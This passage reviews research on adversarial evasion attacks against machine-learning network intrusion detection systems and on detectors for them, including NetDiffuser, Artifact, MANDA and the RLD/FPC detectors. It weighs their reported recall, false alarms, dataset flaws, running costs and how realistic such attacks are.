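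### How impossible flows can inflate recall

In the ten-packet example, the altered rate times the altered duration gives 8.1 packets, but the row still lists 10. A rule that compares these two numbers would flag the flow without a neural network. It would probably catch most FGSM samples too, because FGSM shifts every feature without keeping them consistent with each other.

A detector trained on activations could indirectly learn to recognise feature values that are arithmetically inconsistent. The IDS's training data contained no such combinations, so its neurons may respond to them unusually. High recall would then partly reflect the detector's ability to recognise these inconsistencies, which an attacker who sends real packets never produces.

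Pawlicki reset negative values to zero, which removed one kind of impossible value but wouldn't by itself make totals agree with their parts. D'Angelo and colleagues tested the inter-layer autoencoder in conditions closer to real ones, because their attacks were meant to preserve the function of the traffic.

Recall could be at least as high on adversarial flows that are possible on a real network as on impossible ones. An attacker who controls only a few features may have to change them a lot, and large changes can be easier to detect. Researchers could test this with little extra work by checking each altered flow against the known relations between features and reporting recall separately for the flows that pass.

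### NetDiffuser

Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) observe in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that research on intrusion detection has only partly dealt with attacks designed to evade detectors. Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) address part of this gap in *NetDiffuser* with an attack meant to produce altered flows that are statistically close to real traffic, and therefore hard to detect as adversarial examples. The attack changes only features that depend relatively weakly on the others: 16 in UNSW-NB15, 30 in CICIDS2017 and 27 in CICDDoS2019, a dataset of distributed denial-of-service attacks.

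They tested it against MANDA and Artifact. Artifact is the more relevant of the two here, because it uses the activations of the last hidden layer. It also measures how much the IDS's output varies when some neurons are randomly switched off. The table gives the AUC of both detectors for an IDS with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The ordinary attacks are FGSM, PGD and a related gradient method, and the last column is for NetDiffuser versions of the same three:

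| Dataset | Detector | Ordinary attacks | NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Artifact | 0.96–1.00 | 0.47–0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | MANDA | 0.90–0.92 | 0.72–0.76 |
| CICIDS2017 | Artifact | 0.99–1.00 | 0.53–0.54 |
| CICIDS2017 | MANDA | 0.89–0.94 | 0.86–0.89 |
| CICDDoS2019 | Artifact | 0.92–0.97 | 0.63–0.67 |
| CICDDoS2019 | MANDA | 0.99 | 0.92–0.97 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so Artifact went from excellent to nearly useless on two of the datasets. This is the clearest warning so far about using activation-based detectors on network data. Artifact probably failed because it flags unusual activations, and flows that resemble real traffic produce ordinary ones. MANDA also checks whether the IDS's label for a flow agrees with the flow's neighbours, and the two can still disagree when the flow itself looks normal.

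Kumar and colleagues found that Artifact beat MANDA on the ordinary attacks in UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on CICIDS2017. Both used the same network design, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that differences in data preparation or implementation explain the conflicting results. Rankings of detectors from a single study are therefore not very reliable.

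The results probably overstate the practical damage, because NetDiffuser fooled the IDS much less often than ordinary attacks did. On CICIDS2017, the IDS labelled about 70% of flows correctly under NetDiffuser's version of FGSM, but less than 6% under plain FGSM. The AUC counts all the altered flows, including those that failed to fool the IDS, so it is unknown how well Artifact detects only the flows that succeeded. The ordinary attacks could also change features by up to 0.3, which would have made these attacks easy to detect if the features run from 0 to 1.

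Kumar and colleagues report that NetDiffuser's success rate was up to 29.93% higher than that of ordinary attacks. They measure success by the IDS's accuracy after MANDA filters the traffic, which can be misleading. The 29.93% figure matches the result for a network with five hidden layers on CICDDoS2019. In that test, the attack alone lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 97.4%. Accuracy fell to 64.4% after MANDA filtered the traffic, so most of the attack's measured success came from the filter.

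NetDiffuser also alters features rather than packets. Kumar and colleagues checked a sample of the altered flows by hand for implausible values, but they didn't turn the flows back into traffic. One feature they consider suitable for alteration is the length of the shortest packet that the target sends back, which an attacker can't set directly. The attacker knows everything about the IDS but doesn't use the detector to construct the attack, so an adaptive attacker who did might do even better.

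### An outsider's attack on IoT networks

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows much less, has no access to the IDS and trains substitute models on similar data. The attacker targets networks of connected devices (the Internet of Things, or IoT) and tries to make the IDS label attack traffic as benign by changing only what a sender controls: the duration of a flow and the number of packets and bytes sent.

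They tested four kinds of IDS: a nearest-neighbour rule, a random forest, a single decision tree and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence. All four scored above 90% on precision and recall for unaltered traffic. Their average detection rates on altered attacks were 49% to 64%, but the rates for some types of attack were far lower. For example, XGBoost's rate for distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 100% to 14% on one dataset and from 96% to 38% on the other.

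The defence consisted of 13 small detectors that each used one feature. A fusion rule combined their outputs, giving more weight to detectors that had done well on separate data. With this combined detector in front of the IDS, average detection rates rose to between 60% and 74%. If a flow counts as caught when either model flags it, the better of the two fusion rules caught only about 23–37% of the flows that had evaded the IDS when it ran alone. Debicha and colleagues don't report how many unaltered flows the detector flagged by mistake.

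The experiment gives no direct evidence about detectors that use activations, because it didn't include one and none of the four IDSs has hidden layers. But it does show that keeping an attack within some network constraints doesn't make it easy to detect from the features.

It is less clear whether the altered attacks would still work. The procedure edits recorded flows, recalculates the dependent features and keeps every value within a permitted range, but Debicha and colleagues do not report sending the altered traffic. The average change in duration was at most about 1.2 seconds, which probably matters little to a backdoor but could weaken a flood that depends on sending packets quickly.

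### Two detectors based on timing and reconstruction errors

In July 2026, Bunzel and Siwakoti presented two detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. The detectors protect an IDS that uses an autoencoder and raises alarms based on its reconstruction error. They defend against PANDA, an attack that alters packet timing so that malicious traffic passes as benign. Bunzel and Siwakoti used UQ-IoT, a collection of traffic from real devices such as cameras and smart speakers.

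Neither detector uses hidden layers. The Residual Localisation Detector (RLD) looks at where the autoencoder makes its errors. The IDS receives 235 packets at a time as an image with one packet per row, and the first 32 columns encode the gaps between packets. RLD computes

S = (reconstruction error in the timing columns) / (total reconstruction error)

and flags the image if S is at least 0.16. For cameras, S averaged about 0.04 on unaltered traffic and 0.32 on altered traffic. The other detector, Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency (FPC), is a separate small autoencoder that learns normal packet timing and flags timing that it reconstructs badly.

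| Detector | Altered samples | Missed | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLD | 39,058 | 111 | 0.997 | 2 | 0.9999 |
| FPC | 1,342 | 19 | 0.986 | 1 | 0.9992 |

The abstract gives at least 0.99 for every measure, but FPC's recall was slightly lower. Precision was measured on test sets in which half the samples were adversarial. RLD's false alarm rate is still very low, at about 0.005%. If only 0.01% of samples were adversarial, precision would be about 0.66 for RLD and 0.001 for Pawlicki's forest.

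RLD has a serious weakness that its pooled recall doesn't show. On one device, a smart light bulb, its recall was 0.28 for port scans and 0.24 for service detection, which probes a device for the services it runs. RLD missed 111 altered samples in total, so these two cases can't have made up more than about 150 of the 39,058 altered samples, too few to noticeably affect the pooled recall.

Saving the altered traffic as packet files creates a larger problem, because these files store times in whole microseconds and each packet has to come after the previous one. The altered traffic fooled the IDS while it was held in memory as an image, but when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved it and read it back, the autoencoder's error returned almost to its value for the original attack.

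RLD was tested on the images in memory, which are not quite traffic that anyone could send. FPC was tested on the saved files, but the attack had largely stopped working in those, so the IDS would probably have caught many of the samples without FPC. FPC might also have learned to recognise traces of the conversion to a file. Converting unaltered traffic in the same way would rule this out.

Both detectors focus on timing because PANDA changes nothing else. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could alter other fields instead, and leave adaptive attackers to future work.

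### Errors in the datasets

Some of the unaltered traffic in these experiments is also faulty. Vitorino notes that researchers have found flaws in some CICIDS2017 flows but still use the dataset as a standard benchmark. The original release of its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, contains miscalculated features and incorrect labels, so elShehaby and Matrawy used a corrected version to compare network designs.

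Wrong labels in the dataset affect an activation-based detector mainly through the IDS. An IDS trained on them learns a distorted boundary and produces different activations. The label "adversarial" is still correct, because the researcher decides which flows to alter. Wrong labels can also distort the count of evading samples. Some of the 44 attack flows that Pawlicki's IDS missed before any alteration may have been mislabelled benign flows that the IDS classified correctly.

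Wrongly calculated features could make detection look either easier or harder than it is. If the totals in some genuine flows don't match their parts, a detector can't rely on such mismatches to identify altered flows. But if an error creates a regular pattern in genuine flows and the attack disrupts it, the detector might learn to flag flows that lack the pattern. It would then fail on a network whose software calculates the features correctly.

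Pawlicki's results and the CICIDS2017 results for *TAD*, MANDA and NetDiffuser need confirmation on corrected data. Until the experiments are rerun on it, nobody can tell how much a recall of 0.99 would change.

### Live networks and running cost

The evidence for activation-based detection of adversarial traffic comes from recorded datasets. Neither Pawlicki nor Debicha and colleagues report a trial on a live network, and neither does the NetDiffuser study for Artifact. A live trial would show how many false alarms ordinary traffic causes over weeks, even if no adversarial attack occurred. To measure recall, the operator would also have to send altered attacks through the network.

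Kumar and colleagues report some of the few measured running times. On a desktop computer, MANDA took 50 minutes to process 2,000 flows, or 1.5 seconds per flow. Artifact took 3 minutes and 4 seconds, or about 0.09 seconds per flow if it processed the same number. Keeping up with 340 flows per second would take about 510 such computers for MANDA and 31 for Artifact. Both are research programs not optimised for speed, and the times may include some preparation.

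A random forest like Pawlicki's would probably be much faster, especially as the IDS already calculates the activations. The 13 feature detectors of Debicha and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time a light detector adds. Their complete defence took about 2.3 times as long as a single classifier, which they consider acceptable for real-time use.

An activation-based detector also takes work to maintain. Traffic changes, so an operator may retrain the IDS regularly. In their experiments, elShehaby and Matrawy found that continuous retraining can make adversarial attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in the training data. But each time operators retrain the IDS, they would also have to retrain the detector on newly generated adversarial examples.

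### Whether intruders use gradients

This effort is worthwhile only if somebody carries out such attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that there is abundant evidence from practice that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), who cite this work, report no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade an IDS. A successful evasion may leave no record, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that such attacks don't happen than it would be for attacks that victims always notice.

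Some cases described as real attacks are also weaker evidence of a real threat than they seem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews examples mainly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who would do the same for gain. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

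Attackers' lack of access is another reason for doubt, since an outsider may not know which features a private IDS uses. An attacker who has broken in far enough to see its gradients or output has easier options. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such an attacker could try changes until one works, and that this is no longer a machine learning problem.

Attacks can transfer between models. In a 2026 experiment by Debicha and colleagues, the attacker never used the defender's IDS, but the altered flows still evaded kinds of model they weren't made for. However, the attacker's data came from the other half of the defender's dataset and had the same features. A real outsider would have to guess the features and imitate the network, so the attack would probably transfer less well.

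That attack doesn't need gradients either, because three of the four substitute models are built from decision trees and the fourth is a nearest-neighbour rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one.

elShehaby and Matrawy see three routes that may be feasible for an outsider: blind or random changes to packets, a substitute model built from up-to-date data, and indirect signs of how the IDS reacted. They note that blind changes give inconsistent results, but these require the least knowledge. The detectors of Pawlicki and of the *TAD* study were trained and tested only on attacks that use the gradients of the IDS. Their recall on blind changes to real packets is unknown, although an intruder is more likely to try those.
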